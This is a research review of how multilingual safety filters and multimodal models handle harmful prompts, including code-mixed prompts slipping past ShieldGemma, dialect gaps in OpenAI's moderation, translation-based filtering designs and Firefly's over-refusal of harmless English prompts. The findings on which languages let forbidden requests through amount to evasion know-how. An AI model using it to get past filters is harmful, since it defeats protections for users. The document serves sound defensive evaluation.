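*Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a smaller test by Pakzad and Nissani for the software company Mozilla.ai, looked more closely at how the language of the rules affects a filter's verdicts. The researchers wrote 30 questions about asylum in English and had a person check the Farsi translations. Three language models answered all 60 versions. Three filters (FlowJudge, Glider and one based on GPT-5-nano) then judged each answer twice, once against English rules and once against the same rules in Farsi. A perfectly consistent filter would give the same verdict both times.

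Glider's two scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale for 78 of the 180 answers, or 43%. GPT-5-nano gave only pass-or-fail verdicts, and these changed for about 15% of answers, averaged over three runs. FlowJudge's scores differed by two points or more for only three answers, or less than 2%.

FlowJudge gave nearly every answer a high score, which would make it consistent in any language, so its consistency is not necessarily a sign of good Farsi coverage. Its average was above the human evaluator's for all three language models, and for two of them the gap was much larger in Farsi than in English. With Mistral Small, for instance, FlowJudge averaged 1.18 points above the human score in Farsi and 0.43 in English.

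Pakzad and Nissani also read the filters' explanations. Glider's explanations included names and terms that did not appear in the answer it was judging, and one treated the user as Syrian although the question did not mention nationality. Made-up details like these were more common when the rules or the conversation were in Farsi. This matters for image services that use a language model to check prompts against a written policy, because a plausible explanation in English may rest on a misreading of the original prompt.

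One of the researchers assigned all the human scores. Glider and FlowJudge ran only once, so some of Glider's changes may be random variation rather than an effect of language.

### Separating the causes of a failure

A model may get a lower safety score in another language because it is weak in general, because the language is hard for every model, or because a particular request loses its meaning in translation. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical method from educational testing to separate these causes. It studies whether language models themselves refuse harmful requests, not whether an attached filter blocks them. The results therefore apply most directly to multimodal models that can refuse to draw something, and only by analogy to separate prompt filters.

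The method, item response theory, treats each model as a student and each prompt as an exam question. The probability of a safe response is

P(safe) = σ(*α* × [(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols have these meanings:

- *θ* is the model's general ability to respond safely, and *δ* adjusts it for one language.
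- *β* is the difficulty of the prompt in English.
- *γ* is the extra difficulty of the language across all prompts.
- *τ* is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language, beyond what the other terms predict.
- *α* describes how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are all zero. With invented values of 1 for *α*, 2 for *θ* and 1 for *β*, the probability of a safe response in English is σ(1), or 73%. If *δ* stays at zero in another language but *γ* is 0.3 and *τ* is 0.7, the probability falls to σ(0), or 50%. Most of that loss comes from *τ*, which is specific to the prompt, so a developer would do better to add training examples of that kind of request than to retrain the model on the whole language.

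The equation alone cannot distinguish a hard language from a set of prompts that all happen to be hard in it. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts whose difficulty hardly changed between languages and held their *τ* close to zero. For the other prompts, the method also pulled *τ* towards zero unless the data clearly supported another value.

The researchers used MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages, to test 61 combinations of model and sampling settings from five families of commercial models. They collected ten responses from each combination to each prompt in each language, about 1.9 million in all. GPT-5.2 judged whether the responses were safe, and it agreed with human evaluators on at least 93% of a sample when the only options were safe and unsafe. The overall rate of unsafe responses ranged from 2.3% to 28.1% across the combinations.

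English had the highest rate of unsafe responses in 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 from the Grok family. Those 16 averaged 22.0% unsafe responses in English and 12.3% in the safest language. Zhang and colleagues found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's responses, too few to explain the difference. Grok therefore differs from the diffusion models that drew damaged pictures because they failed to understand Chinese prompts. On a second set of prompts, English was the least safe language in 22 of 53 configurations, though the models involved were partly different.

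Safeguards do not always weaken as a language's training data gets scarcer. Abdullahi and colleagues found that two filters, PolyGuard and CultureGuard, missed a larger share of rule-breaking conversations in English than in African languages.

The models' responses did vary more from one attempt to the next in low-resource languages, so a single test run is less reliable in those languages. Depending on the language, 17% to 44% of the prompts outside the fixed 40 were harder than in English even after allowing for the language's general difficulty, and the shares were largest in the languages with the least training data. An average for the whole language can hide these prompt-specific difficulties.

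The prompts with the highest *τ* were more often about physical things, such as weapons and theft, than about abstract subjects, such as discrimination. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models represented physical concepts less consistently across languages than abstract ones. If prompt filters have the same weakness, it would affect image generators more than chatbots, because image prompts mostly describe physical things.

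Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, but bad translations produced some of the extreme values. One of these translations turned a request about hot-wiring a car into a request about warming it. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found notable problems or worse in 11% of the MultiJail translations they rated, although its creators had presented the set as natively translated.

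Some prompts had a high *τ* despite a perfect translation. The native speakers examined 30 of these and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. A few referred to things specific to one country, such as American social security numbers, while others sounded less threatening or less specific in the new language. Thirty prompts are too few to show how common this is, but even a correct translation can evidently lose the features a safeguard learned to recognise.

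## What happened when other languages were tested on real systems?

### Code-mixed prompts from Ghana, Nigeria and India

Most tests of multilingual safety rely on translated English requests. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) instead worked with students at four universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India, who wrote their own prompts in whatever language they preferred. Some prompts are code-mixed, meaning they use two or more languages in one sentence, as many people there do every day.

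Each prompt produced 12 pictures from a mix of image models, including versions of Stable Diffusion and Imagen, with the models' names hidden. The students submitted the pictures they considered harmful and explained why, and faculty supervisors checked the submissions. The dataset, PLACES, contains 26,139 pairs of prompt and picture, from 20,553 different prompts. Since somebody judged at least one picture from every prompt to be harmful, these are prompts that a generator really can turn into harmful pictures. (Some of the pictures were harmful only because the model misunderstood a local reference and drew something insulting.)

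Rastogi and colleagues tested whether code-mixing gets prompts past text filters. They used Google Translate to put the non-English parts of the code-mixed prompts into English, then ran both versions through two filters. These were ShieldGemma, Google's open filter for English, and Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity.

| Verdict | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in both versions | 3.33% | 15.66% |
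| Flagged only in English | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Flagged only when code-mixed | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Passed in both versions | 92.97% | 74.10% |

ShieldGemma flagged 5.46% of the prompts in English but passed 39% of those when they were code-mixed. Perspective API flagged 20.93% in English but passed about 25% of those when they were code-mixed. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that code-mixed prompts can get past filters that would flag the English versions.

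Verdicts also changed in the other direction. ShieldGemma passed the English versions of 32% of the code-mixed prompts it flagged, and for Perspective API the figure was 24%. Code-mixing lowered the share of flagged prompts from 5.46% to 4.90% for ShieldGemma and from 20.93% to 20.63% for Perspective API. If the other language were only hiding harmful words from the filters, most of the changes should have been from flagged to passed.

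McNemar's test, a standard check for paired verdicts like these, uses only the prompts whose verdict changed. If *E* is the number flagged only in English and *M* the number flagged only when code-mixed, then

*z* = (*E* − *M*) / √(*E* + *M*)

and a value above 1.96 is conventionally too large to put down to chance. About a fifth of the prompts in PLACES switch language within a sentence, which is roughly 4,100 prompts. If the filters received all of these, *z* is about 1.9 for ShieldGemma, just short of the threshold, and 0.6 for Perspective API. Even if all 20,553 prompts had been code-mixed, Perspective API's value would be only 1.3. ShieldGemma may therefore be slightly weaker on code-mixed prompts, while for Perspective API there is no good evidence of a net loss.

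Much of the two-way change could come from prompts that score close to a filter's threshold, where almost any rewording can change the verdict. Rewording each English prompt and counting the changed verdicts would have measured this effect, but the study has no such control. Translation may also have contributed, since Google Translate's wording may be blunter or milder than the student's.

It is also uncertain which prompts were really code-mixed. An automatic tool identified the languages, and Rastogi and colleagues' analysis of the most frequent ones includes Japanese and Indonesian. Few people in Cape Coast, Kano, Mangalore or Phagwara write in either, so the tool probably mislabelled some names and short local words.

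Even if the changes mostly cancel out, they matter to people who write this way. For about one prompt in ten, the language determined whether Perspective API flagged it. Some of these flags were plainly false blocks. One request for a picture of a man holding a rope was flagged when the word for rope was in a local language but passed when it was in English.

Most of what the filters let through had little to do with language. ShieldGemma passed 93% of the prompts in both versions, although every prompt had led to a picture that a student found harmful. The most common harm in PLACES is stereotyping and bias, which often isn't visible in the prompt's wording, so a perfect translation would not have helped much.

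Kim and colleagues did find a loss in one direction in a smaller test, which extended their work on English dialects to German and Arabic. They had a language model translate forbidden prompts into the standard form of each language and then into a regional variety. OpenAI's Moderation API caught 31.9% of the prompts in Standard German and 27.7% in Modern Standard Arabic, close to its 30.0% in standard English. The catch rate was 7.7 percentage points lower in one regional variety and 2.5 lower in the other. Both drops were statistically significant, and the false block rate hardly changed.

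The filter therefore worked as well in standard German as in English, but worse in a regional form of German. A provider that tests only the standard language would not notice the drop. The more basic problem is that the filter missed about seven in ten forbidden prompts even in the standard languages.

### Blocking rates in English and Dutch

In *Unsafe Synthetic Image Generation*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Pladet (2024) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL·E 3 in English and Dutch, using 500 violent and 500 sexually explicit prompts in each language. Pladet measured both what the systems blocked and what they generated. Both systems are now out of date, but the thesis's definition of failure is still useful.

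Pladet counted a weak spot only if three things were true of a language:

- The system blocked significantly fewer prompts in it.
- The pictures matched their prompts at least about as well as in the other language.
- More of the pictures were unsafe.

The second condition rules out cases where the generator failed to follow the language, and the third checks that the missed prompts led to harm. CLIP scored how well the pictures matched the prompts, and Pladet graded their safety by hand. Because CLIP learned mainly from English captions, its scores may be too low for Dutch prompts, which would make the test more likely to miss a weakness.

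Stable Diffusion blocked 58% of the sexually explicit prompts in English but only 11% in Dutch. Pladet found that in most cases, a lower blocking rate did not lead to more unsafe pictures, so this gap did not meet the definition of a failure.

The likely reason is that Stable Diffusion's built-in filter checks the finished picture, not the prompt, so Dutch could lower the blocking rate only by changing what the model drew. A model that partly understands a sexually explicit prompt will often draw something harmless, which the filter correctly allows. The filter also targets sexual content, which explains why it blocked none of the violent prompts in either language.

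The only weakness Pladet found appeared in a second round, which used reworded versions of the sexually explicit prompts that Stable Diffusion had blocked. It blocked 75% of these in English and 37% in Dutch, and 93.1% of the English pictures were safe, compared with 88.9% of the Dutch ones. The safety percentages come from very few pictures, because only 288 English prompts and 57 Dutch ones had been blocked in the first round. The second round produced about 72 English pictures, 5 of them unsafe, and 36 Dutch ones, 4 of them unsafe. With one fewer unsafe Dutch picture, the difference in safety would have shrunk by two-thirds. The blocking rates clearly differ, but there is only weak evidence that this did any harm.

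DALL·E 3 blocked 95% of the sexually explicit prompts in English and 94% in Dutch. The rates were probably so close because it translated Dutch prompts into English before rewriting them. It blocked almost half of the violent prompts in English and a larger share in Dutch. Rewriting usually lowered the prompts' toxicity scores from Perspective API, but not those of the violent Dutch prompts.

In 2025, Villa and colleagues tested DALL·E 3 with 42 base prompts in far more languages, 27 in all, and concluded that gaps in its safeguards left it vulnerable to forbidden requests in low-resource languages. Both studies tested DALL·E 3, which newer models have since replaced. OpenAI's overall safety results for its current Images 2.5 models don't show whether the gaps have closed.

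Other researchers have built attacks that exploit language gaps, but success rates for prompts designed to evade filters are a poor guide to how often filters fail when people write normally.

### Newer generators in English and Chinese

The most recent comparison, *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026), covers eight image models but only two languages. The researchers tested requests for hateful pictures in which animals or a toy character stand in for a human group. They combined 35 scenes with five characters and ran each combination three times, for 525 requests per model in each language. At least two people labelled every picture.

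The study reports the share of requests that ended in a hateful picture. This share is effectively the coverage gap for the whole system, including any check on the finished image.

For seven of the eight models, including two from Google and one from ByteDance, the share was between 92% and 100% in both English and Chinese. The rate at which they returned any picture differed by no more than 2.2 percentage points between the two languages. These models treated the languages equally because they stopped almost nothing in either, so a provider that checked only for differences between languages would have missed the problem.

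The exception was OpenAI's GPT Image 2, which returned a picture for 55.8% of the English requests and 77.3% of the Chinese ones. Every picture it returned was hateful. A poor understanding of Chinese would have led to fewer hateful pictures, so it cannot explain the increase. The result is consistent with a safeguard that works less well in Chinese. GPT Image 2 was also the only model that stopped a substantial share of the English requests.

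Chu and colleagues warn that the figures do not establish that there is a language-specific filter. A request can fail to return a picture without being refused, and the test cannot distinguish a prompt filter from the model's own refusals. The 525 requests also come from only 35 scenes, so a difference of 21.5 points is equivalent to seven or eight scenes having a different outcome. The scenes came from an English-language forum, and some may sound milder in Chinese. The difference is large enough to justify a follow-up with more scenes, but it does not show that GPT Image 2 is generally less likely to block forbidden requests in Chinese.

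In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked five image models from Google and OpenAI to illustrate 55 hateful stories over several turns of conversation. They ran each story in English and Chinese and in three visual styles, repeating each combination three times. The models returned a full set of pictures in 4,717 of 4,950 attempts, and people judged whether those pictures conveyed the hateful story.

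Two older models completed about 65% of the stories in Chinese and 97% to 99% in English. The newer models completed nearly all of them in both languages. The researchers do not treat the lower Chinese rates as evidence of stronger safety, because a model that follows Chinese less well or draws Chinese writing badly will also complete fewer stories. If that explains the gap, Chinese users of the older models had no real protection, and the gap closed because the newer models handle Chinese better.

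### Multimodal models that answer in words

Three other studies cover more languages, but they tested models that read text and pictures and reply in words. The researchers attached no separate filter, so the results, like those of Zhang and colleagues, reflect how reliably the models themselves refuse. These results apply to prompt filters only by analogy.

In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) gave harmful requests in seven languages to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2-VL. They drew three samples of 140 requests and presented each request both as typed text and as text in an image. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was harmful and whether the model had refused.

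Typed requests rarely produced harmful answers in any language. The highest rate was 11%, from Llama 4 Scout in English. When the same words appeared in an image, the average rate across the seven languages rose from about 1% to 16% for GPT-4.1 mini, from 5% to 10% for Llama 4 Scout and from 3% to 12% for Qwen2-VL. Almost all of the increase was in languages other than English, and it was generally largest in those with less training text.

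Averaged over the languages, GPT-4.1 mini refused 82% of the typed requests and 65% of those inside pictures. This drop of 17 percentage points is close to the 15-point rise in its harmful answers, so the model seems to have read most of the pictures correctly and then failed to refuse. A model that couldn't read them would have refused less often without giving more harmful answers.

Derner and Batistič used machine translation and checked only some of the translations and verdicts by hand. All seven languages use the Latin alphabet, and the models are well behind current models.

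*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the three studies, found almost no overall difference between languages. It tested 11 open models, which people can run on their own hardware, on a new set of 100,440 harmful picture-text pairs in ten languages. GPT-5 judged the answers and agreed with human evaluators on 93% of a sample. In about half of the pairs, the text makes the harmful request and the picture is innocuous. In the rest, most of the harm is in the picture and the text is fairly innocent.

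| Source of the harm | Harmful answers, English and Chinese | Harmful answers, eight other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 44.1% | 47.9% |
| Picture | 34.4% | 31.7% |
| Both sets together | 39.3% | 40.0% |

The overall rates are close because two opposite differences nearly cancel. When the harm is in the text, a model only has to understand the question to answer it, and the models refused less reliably outside English and Chinese. When the harm is in the picture, the model must also connect the question to the picture and often read writing in it. Shi and colleagues think the models do this better in English and Chinese, so they reach the harmful answer more often in those languages. Each pattern held in six of the seven model families, though not the same six.

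The models gave less protection against harmful text in the other eight languages than in English and Chinese. They also refused a slightly higher share of harmless requests in those languages, 2.8% on average compared with 1.9%.

Shi and colleagues class only English and Chinese as high-resource languages, so their other group includes French, German and Spanish, which have plenty of training text. The small overall difference between the two groups therefore cannot be assumed to hold for languages with little training text.

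Newer models were safer overall, but the difference between the two groups grew. Shi and colleagues compared three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models on the pairs where the text carries the harm:

| Model generation | Harmful answers, English and Chinese | Harmful answers, eight other languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 67.8% | 70.3% | 2.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 49.7% | 56.6% | 7.0 points |
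| Qwen3-VL | 23.8% | 35.7% | 11.9 points |

Qwen3-VL gave harmful answers less often than Qwen2-VL in every language group, but the rate fell by almost two-thirds in English and Chinese and by only about half in the other languages. The gap also appears beyond small open models. In a separate test of stronger models, Gemini 3 gave harmful answers to 14.7% of the pairs with harmful text when the language was English or Chinese, and to 28.1% when it was one of the others.

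A low rate of harmful answers does not necessarily mean that a model is safe, as the comparison by Leng and colleagues showed with the diffusion models that scored zero on Chinese prompts. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) looked for the same problem in models that answer in words. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, they tested three models in 12 languages and recorded refusals as well as unsafe answers.

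Two of the models, PALO and Parrot, had learned to handle pictures in several languages mainly from translated examples added late in training. They gave unsafe answers to between 24% and 33% of typed harmful requests in languages with plenty of training text, but only 4% to 11% in several languages with less. The models rarely refused in those languages, so greater caution does not explain the lower rates. Instead, they described things that were not in the picture, repeated filler text or went off topic, which Malik and colleagues call "safety-by-failure".

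The third model, Qwen3-VL, had multilingual data at every stage of its training and showed the reverse pattern. It gave unsafe answers to 3% of the requests in English, its lowest rate, and up to 16% in other languages. Its highest rates were in languages where PALO had seemed safest. A provider that had used PALO's results to decide which languages needed work would have given these the lowest priority, and then had more unsafe answers in them when it switched to a better model.

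Malik and colleagues attribute the contrast to how deeply multilingual data was integrated into training. That is plausible, but Qwen3-VL also has a newer and stronger language model, and three models are too few to separate the causes. Malik and colleagues also describe Qwen3-VL's behaviour as genuine safety across languages, but their figures for text inside pictures don't fully support this. In those tests, the model gave unsafe answers in 5% to 16% of cases and refused in 4% to 21%. At least 63% of its answers were therefore neither unsafe nor refusals, and some of those may also be misunderstandings.

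Models' ability to read text in pictures may also explain why the other two studies seem to disagree. Derner and Batistič found more harmful answers in languages with less training text when requests were inside pictures, while Shi and colleagues found slightly fewer in languages other than English and Chinese when the harmful content was in the picture. Derner and Batistič used only the Latin alphabet, in clean type, which the models could probably read in all seven languages, so the differences between languages came mainly from how often the models refused. Shi and colleagues included Arabic, Japanese and Russian, and many of their pictures required the model to interpret a scene as well as read words. PALO's rates of both unsafe answers and refusals fell almost to zero for text in several non-Latin scripts.

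## Does translating the prompt before filtering close the gap?

If a filter works well in English but badly in Hindi, the obvious fix is to translate Hindi prompts into English before filtering them. DALL·E 3 translated Dutch prompts into English first, and it blocked nearly the same share of sexually explicit prompts in both languages. How much translation helps depends on whether the generator then receives the original prompt or the translation.

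In one design, the filter checks the English translation, but the generator receives the user's original words. In the other, both receive the translation. In an invented example, users send 1,000 forbidden requests in a language that the generator handles perfectly. The translation drops the forbidden element from 80 of them, perhaps by giving a slang term its harmless literal meaning. The filter passes all 80 because their translations contain nothing forbidden. It also misses 46 (5%) of the other 920.

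- If the generator reads the originals, all 126 requests end in a forbidden picture, or 12.6%.
- If the generator reads the translations, only 46 do, or 4.6%. In the other 80 cases the generator has lost the forbidden element too, so it draws something harmless.

Let *t* be the share of requests in which the translation drops the forbidden element, and *m* the filter's miss rate on the rest. The first design fails for *t* + (1 − *t*)*m* of the requests and the second for (1 − *t*)*m*. The difference is *t*, so sharing the translation between the filter and the generator prevents more failures when the translation drops the forbidden element more often.

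The comparison can reverse if the generator handles the original language very poorly. Suppose it can draw 5% of the requests from the original text and 90% from English, and that the filter's misses are spread evenly across requests. The first design then fails for 0.05 × 12.6%, or 0.6%, of requests, and the second for 0.90 × 4.6%, or 4.1%. The second fails more often because translation lets the generator draw many more requests, forbidden as well as harmless. The same system would fail for 4.5% of requests written in English, so a shared translation brings the failure rate close to the English level both for languages the generator handles well and for those it handles very poorly.

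The argument also assumes that the translation is entirely in English. Translation software sometimes leaves a word untranslated when it does not recognise it. The filter and the generator then receive the same text, but a generator with a multilingual encoder may understand the untranslated word when the filter does not.

### How translation quality varies

In the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), the Google Translate Research Team measured translation quality by language for three sizes of TranslateGemma, a family of open translation models. The team used MetricX, an automatic score that runs from 0 (best) to 25 (worst).

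| From English into | 27 billion parameters | 12 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.19 | 1.36 | 1.93 |
| Hindi | 3.52 | 3.69 | 4.33 |
| Swahili (Kenya) | 4.45 | 5.36 | 10.65 |
| Icelandic | 5.69 | 7.93 | 15.54 |
| Zulu | 6.99 | 10.73 | 18.29 |
| Average of 55 language pairs | 3.09 | 3.60 | 5.32 |

The smallest model scores less than one point below the largest in German, but more than 11 points below it in Zulu. When the filter and generator share a translation, the generator cannot start until the translator finishes, so a provider has a reason to choose a small, fast translator. The table suggests that a small one is good enough for German but not for Zulu. The first design avoids some of the delay because the generator can start on the original text while the translator and filter are still working, and the service can discard the picture if the filter rejects the prompt.

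These scores are for translation out of English, but an English filter needs translation into English. Models may well do better in that direction, because they are trained on far more English than Zulu. The team's human evaluation included only one pair into English, from Japanese. Professional translators marked the errors, and the largest TranslateGemma model scored 13.4, worse than the 11.6 of the general-purpose Gemma 3 model it came from (lower is better here too). The team traced the decline to mistranslated names. Some image-generation rules concern real people, and an English filter cannot recognise a politician whose name the translator has garbled. If the generator receives the same garbled name, it probably won't draw the politician either.

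MetricX may also overstate TranslateGemma's quality, because the team used a version of the metric as one of the rewards in training. From English into German, the largest TranslateGemma model scored 1.19 and Gemma 3 scored 1.63 (lower is better), but human evaluators rated the two about the same.

More importantly, a provider has to measure *t* directly, by translating a set of forbidden requests and counting how many keep their meaning. A provider can't get *t* from a general quality score, because one wrong word barely affects the score of a long passage but can remove the only forbidden element from a ten-word prompt.

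Code-mixed prompts cause a different problem because the instruction that the Google Translate team recommends for TranslateGemma names a single source language. No setting is right for a sentence that is half Hindi and half English. Hindi typed in Latin letters is probably harder to translate too, because its spelling varies. The TranslateGemma report has no scores for either kind of text. In the PLACES study, translating the code-mixed prompts changed filter verdicts in both directions, so a provider cannot assume that translation only makes a filter stricter.

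### What harmless prompts lose

Sending the same translation to the filter and the generator is safer than translating only for the filter, because the generator never receives what the translator dropped. But the translator can also drop details from a harmless prompt, and then the user gets the wrong picture.

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CTA-Flux*, make this objection for Chinese. In one of their examples, the English word "crane" can mean a bird or a machine on a building site, but the Chinese word for the bird doesn't have the second meaning, so translation introduces an ambiguity. They also argue that some Chinese words carry connotations and symbols with no concise English equivalent, and that describing a person in English tends to produce Western faces and settings, while a Chinese description would produce Chinese ones.

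Their alternative is an adapter for FLUX.1. It uses a language model that handles Chinese to encode the prompt, and new layers feed the result into the image model, whose original parameters stay fixed. The researchers first trained the adapter on Chinese and English captions to bring the Chinese encodings closer to the English ones. They then trained it only on Chinese captions, including many about festivals, food and traditional clothing.

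The measurements support the objection less well than the examples do. Gong and colleagues never tested the unmodified model on Chinese prompts translated into English, which would have been the obvious comparison. The closest substitute is a test on captions of everyday photographs, in which the unmodified model was given English captions, roughly what a perfect translator would produce. It scored a Fréchet Inception Distance of 16.39, while the adapted model scored 20.57 with Chinese captions (lower is better). However, everyday scenes have little cultural meaning to lose in translation, so this is not a fair test of the objection either.

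A second test showed no clear shift towards Chinese culture. It used prompts that named no culture and measured how close the pictures were to the words "Chinese" and "Caucasian". For pictures of people, the adapter raised the "Chinese" score from 2.00 to 2.34 but raised the "Caucasian" score more, from 4.18 to 5.22. For buildings, the "Chinese" score fell from 3.67 to 3.15.

Gong and colleagues report that the adapted model worked best when it received the Chinese prompt and an English version together, but they give no figures. A provider that did this would lose the benefit of a shared translation. The generator would again receive the user's original words, including anything the translator had dropped, so the filter would need to understand Chinese as well.

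Translation should also remove some things the user won't miss, such as the national stereotypes that *SoS* found image models adding just because a prompt was in a particular language. A provider can restore some cultural context separately. According to Adobe's *Terminology*, a page for developers who use its Firefly image generator, a locale setting makes pictures more relevant to a chosen region. If the developer leaves it out, Firefly infers the region from the user's profile and browser settings. This could produce local faces and streets without giving the generator the original prompt, but it would not show which kind of crane the user meant.

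A service could also show users the English translation and let them correct it. This would fix the crane error without weakening the shared design, as long as the filter reads the corrected version, but it would only help people who read some English.

### Translating only where the filter is weak

A provider can limit these drawbacks by translating only prompts in languages where the filter doesn't work well. If the filter works well in French, for example, both the filter and the generator can read French prompts directly.

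If the generator reads the original text either way, the earlier formula implies that translation reduces the gap only when the filter's miss rate on the original is higher than *t* + (1 − *t*)*m*. With the invented numbers above, that threshold is 12.6%. A filter that misses 10% of forbidden requests in French should therefore run on the original French, while one that misses 50% in another language should run on a translation.

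Languages with few training examples for filters often have little text for training translators too, so *t* will tend to be high where the filter is weakest. Translation can still be worthwhile there. If it dropped the forbidden element from 30% of requests, the failure rate would be 33.5%, which is poor but better than the 50% without translation. If the generator also read the translation, the rate would fall to 3.5%, but translation errors would spoil many pictures for people with harmless requests.

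Selective translation seems the best version of the idea because it spares most users the delay and loss of meaning, but the service must identify the language of each prompt.

### Refusing unsupported languages

A provider that can detect languages could more simply refuse every prompt in a language its filter does not cover. If detection were perfect, this would reduce the coverage gap in those languages to zero, but it would also block every harmless prompt in them, a false block rate of 100%.

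Language detection is far from perfect on short prompts, because a detector combines evidence from each word or group of letters and a short prompt provides little. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a detector starts with even odds, that each ordinary English word makes English three times as likely, and that the name "Hamburg" makes it 20 times less likely. For "Hamburg harbour", the odds are 20 to 3 against English, and the service refuses the prompt. For "a photo of Hamburg harbour at night", the six ordinary English words raise the odds to about 36 to 1 in favour of English.

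Something like this happened when Adobe launched Firefly in March 2023 for English prompts only. In *Unsupported Language notification on English words* (2023), a thread on Adobe's forum, users listed harmless English prompts that Firefly had refused as foreign. For one user, Firefly refused "Hamburg" but accepted "Berlin" and "Frankfurt". Other users had trouble with "Volkswagen", "haute couture" and the Latin name of a houseplant. One user who wanted a car outside the "Chinese Mann theatre" in Hollywood thought Firefly was rejecting "Chinese", but an Adobe employee suspected "Mann", and the user confirmed it. Another employee found that Firefly refused "Mandelbrot fractal fire" but accepted the same prompt with "fractals".

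The thread is a collection of complaints, so it gives no error rate, but Adobe staff acknowledged the bug. In April 2026, after Firefly had begun accepting other languages, an Adobe help page still warned that it sometimes mistakes short English prompts for an unsupported language, and advised users to write at least three words.

Prompts that mix languages are harder still, because a detector that gives the whole prompt one label mislabels part of it. If it labels the prompt English, the filter has to handle the other language untranslated. If it chooses the other language, the service may refuse a prompt written the way someone ordinarily writes. Labelling each word separately would help, but names and borrowed words belong to several languages.

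People who write only in an unsupported language lose the service completely, while those who also know English can switch. Language detection errors also block people who mix languages, as well as English speakers who mention foreign names, places or art. Refusal is defensible as a temporary measure when a provider has no usable filter for a language, but it mostly harms people who asked for nothing forbidden.

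### What Google and Adobe disclose

Within months, Firefly went from refusing non-English prompts to translating them. Adobe (2023) announced in July 2023 that Firefly would accept prompts in more than 100 languages. Adobe (2024) later explained on a help page that Microsoft Translator translated these prompts into English, and warned that translation might make the images inaccurate or unexpected.

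Firefly's generator apparently received only a translation of the prompt. In *add text in french*, a post on Adobe's forum, Deut321112 (2025) complained that French words meant to appear inside a picture came out in English. A volunteer expert, who did not work for Adobe, replied that Firefly translates the whole prompt before the model receives it. If the prompt filter also checked that translation, Firefly used the safer design, but Adobe's help page does not say which text the filter checked. Adobe's current requirements page lists 30 languages for the menus, but for prompts it says only that users can write in "various languages", and it does not mention translation.

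According to Google Cloud's documentation, Imagen also translated prompts for its generator, but only from a list of supported languages. It passed prompts in other languages through unchanged, the opposite of Firefly's early policy. This is fairly safe while the generator understands only English, but it opens a gap if the generator has learned a language that the filter has not.

Google Cloud's instructions are also inconsistent about when translation happens. French and German are on the general list of supported languages but missing from the values developers can set through the programming interface. According to the top of the page, Imagen detects the language if the developer does not specify one, but further down the default is listed as English. A developer who left the setting out could not tell from these instructions whether the service would translate a Hindi prompt.

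Google is replacing Imagen with multimodal Gemini models. Its *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* gave 17 August 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for all Imagen models, and its *Nano Banana image generation* confirms that they are no longer available through the Gemini API, Google's interface for developers. Google Cloud's *Gemini image generation limitations* recommends five languages for best performance with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 15 with the stronger Gemini 3 Pro Image, and does not mention translation.

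If these models read prompts in the original language, as the recommendations suggest, the filter and the generator no longer share a translation by default. A company that builds on the models can translate each prompt for both and accept the loss of meaning. Otherwise, its filter must either check a translation that the generator doesn't receive, which is the weaker design, or handle the user's language directly.

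## Can a classifier be trained to cover every language the generator knows?

Unless the filter and the generator receive the same translation of the prompt, the filter has to handle whatever language the user writes in. But labelled examples of forbidden and harmless requests are scarce in most languages. Researchers have dealt with this shortage by translating a large English collection, concentrating on one region, or training on a few languages and relying on what the filter learns to transfer to the rest.

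### A large translated collection

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million were translations of an English collection of chatbot prompts and answers, and each translation kept the label of its original. The rest were real conversations between people and chatbots, which GPT-4o labelled.

To check the translations, Kumar and colleagues had three people rate each of 50 examples per language and label both the original and the translation as harmful or safe. Average translation quality ranged from 76 out of 100 for Japanese to 85 for Hindi. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the majority labels for translations and their originals agreed at 0.76 in Japanese and at least 0.91 in every other language. The raters agreed much less with one another about the English originals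 (0.34 to 0.48), so deciding what counts as harmful was a bigger problem than translation.

Kumar and colleagues adapted three general language models. The version based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had an F1 score of 87 on 29,000 translated test items, compared with 68 for Llama Guard 3, the best of the other open filters. That test shares its English source with most of the training data, so results on other test sets are more informative:

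| Test set | F1, English | F1, multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 93.9 | 86.4 |
| RTP-LX | 91.3 | 83.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 74.4 | 69.5 |
| XSafety | 72.1 | 35.3 |

The smallest version, with half a billion parameters, matched the larger one on MultiJail in English but scored only 73.6 on the multilingual version. A small classifier that looks adequate in English may therefore be a poor choice for other languages.

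The multilingual averages can hide languages in which PolyGuard does badly. On separate sets of toxic text, the larger Qwen-based version caught 84% of the examples in Portuguese but only 46% in Thai, although both were among its 17 languages. It caught 65% in Ukrainian, which was not one of the 17. The sets also differ in content, so language may not explain the whole difference. Kumar and colleagues give no false block rates for individual languages. They say they could not extend PolyGuard to low-resource languages because good enough translation models did not exist. PolyGuard scored about 61 in Abdullahi and colleagues' test of ten African languages.

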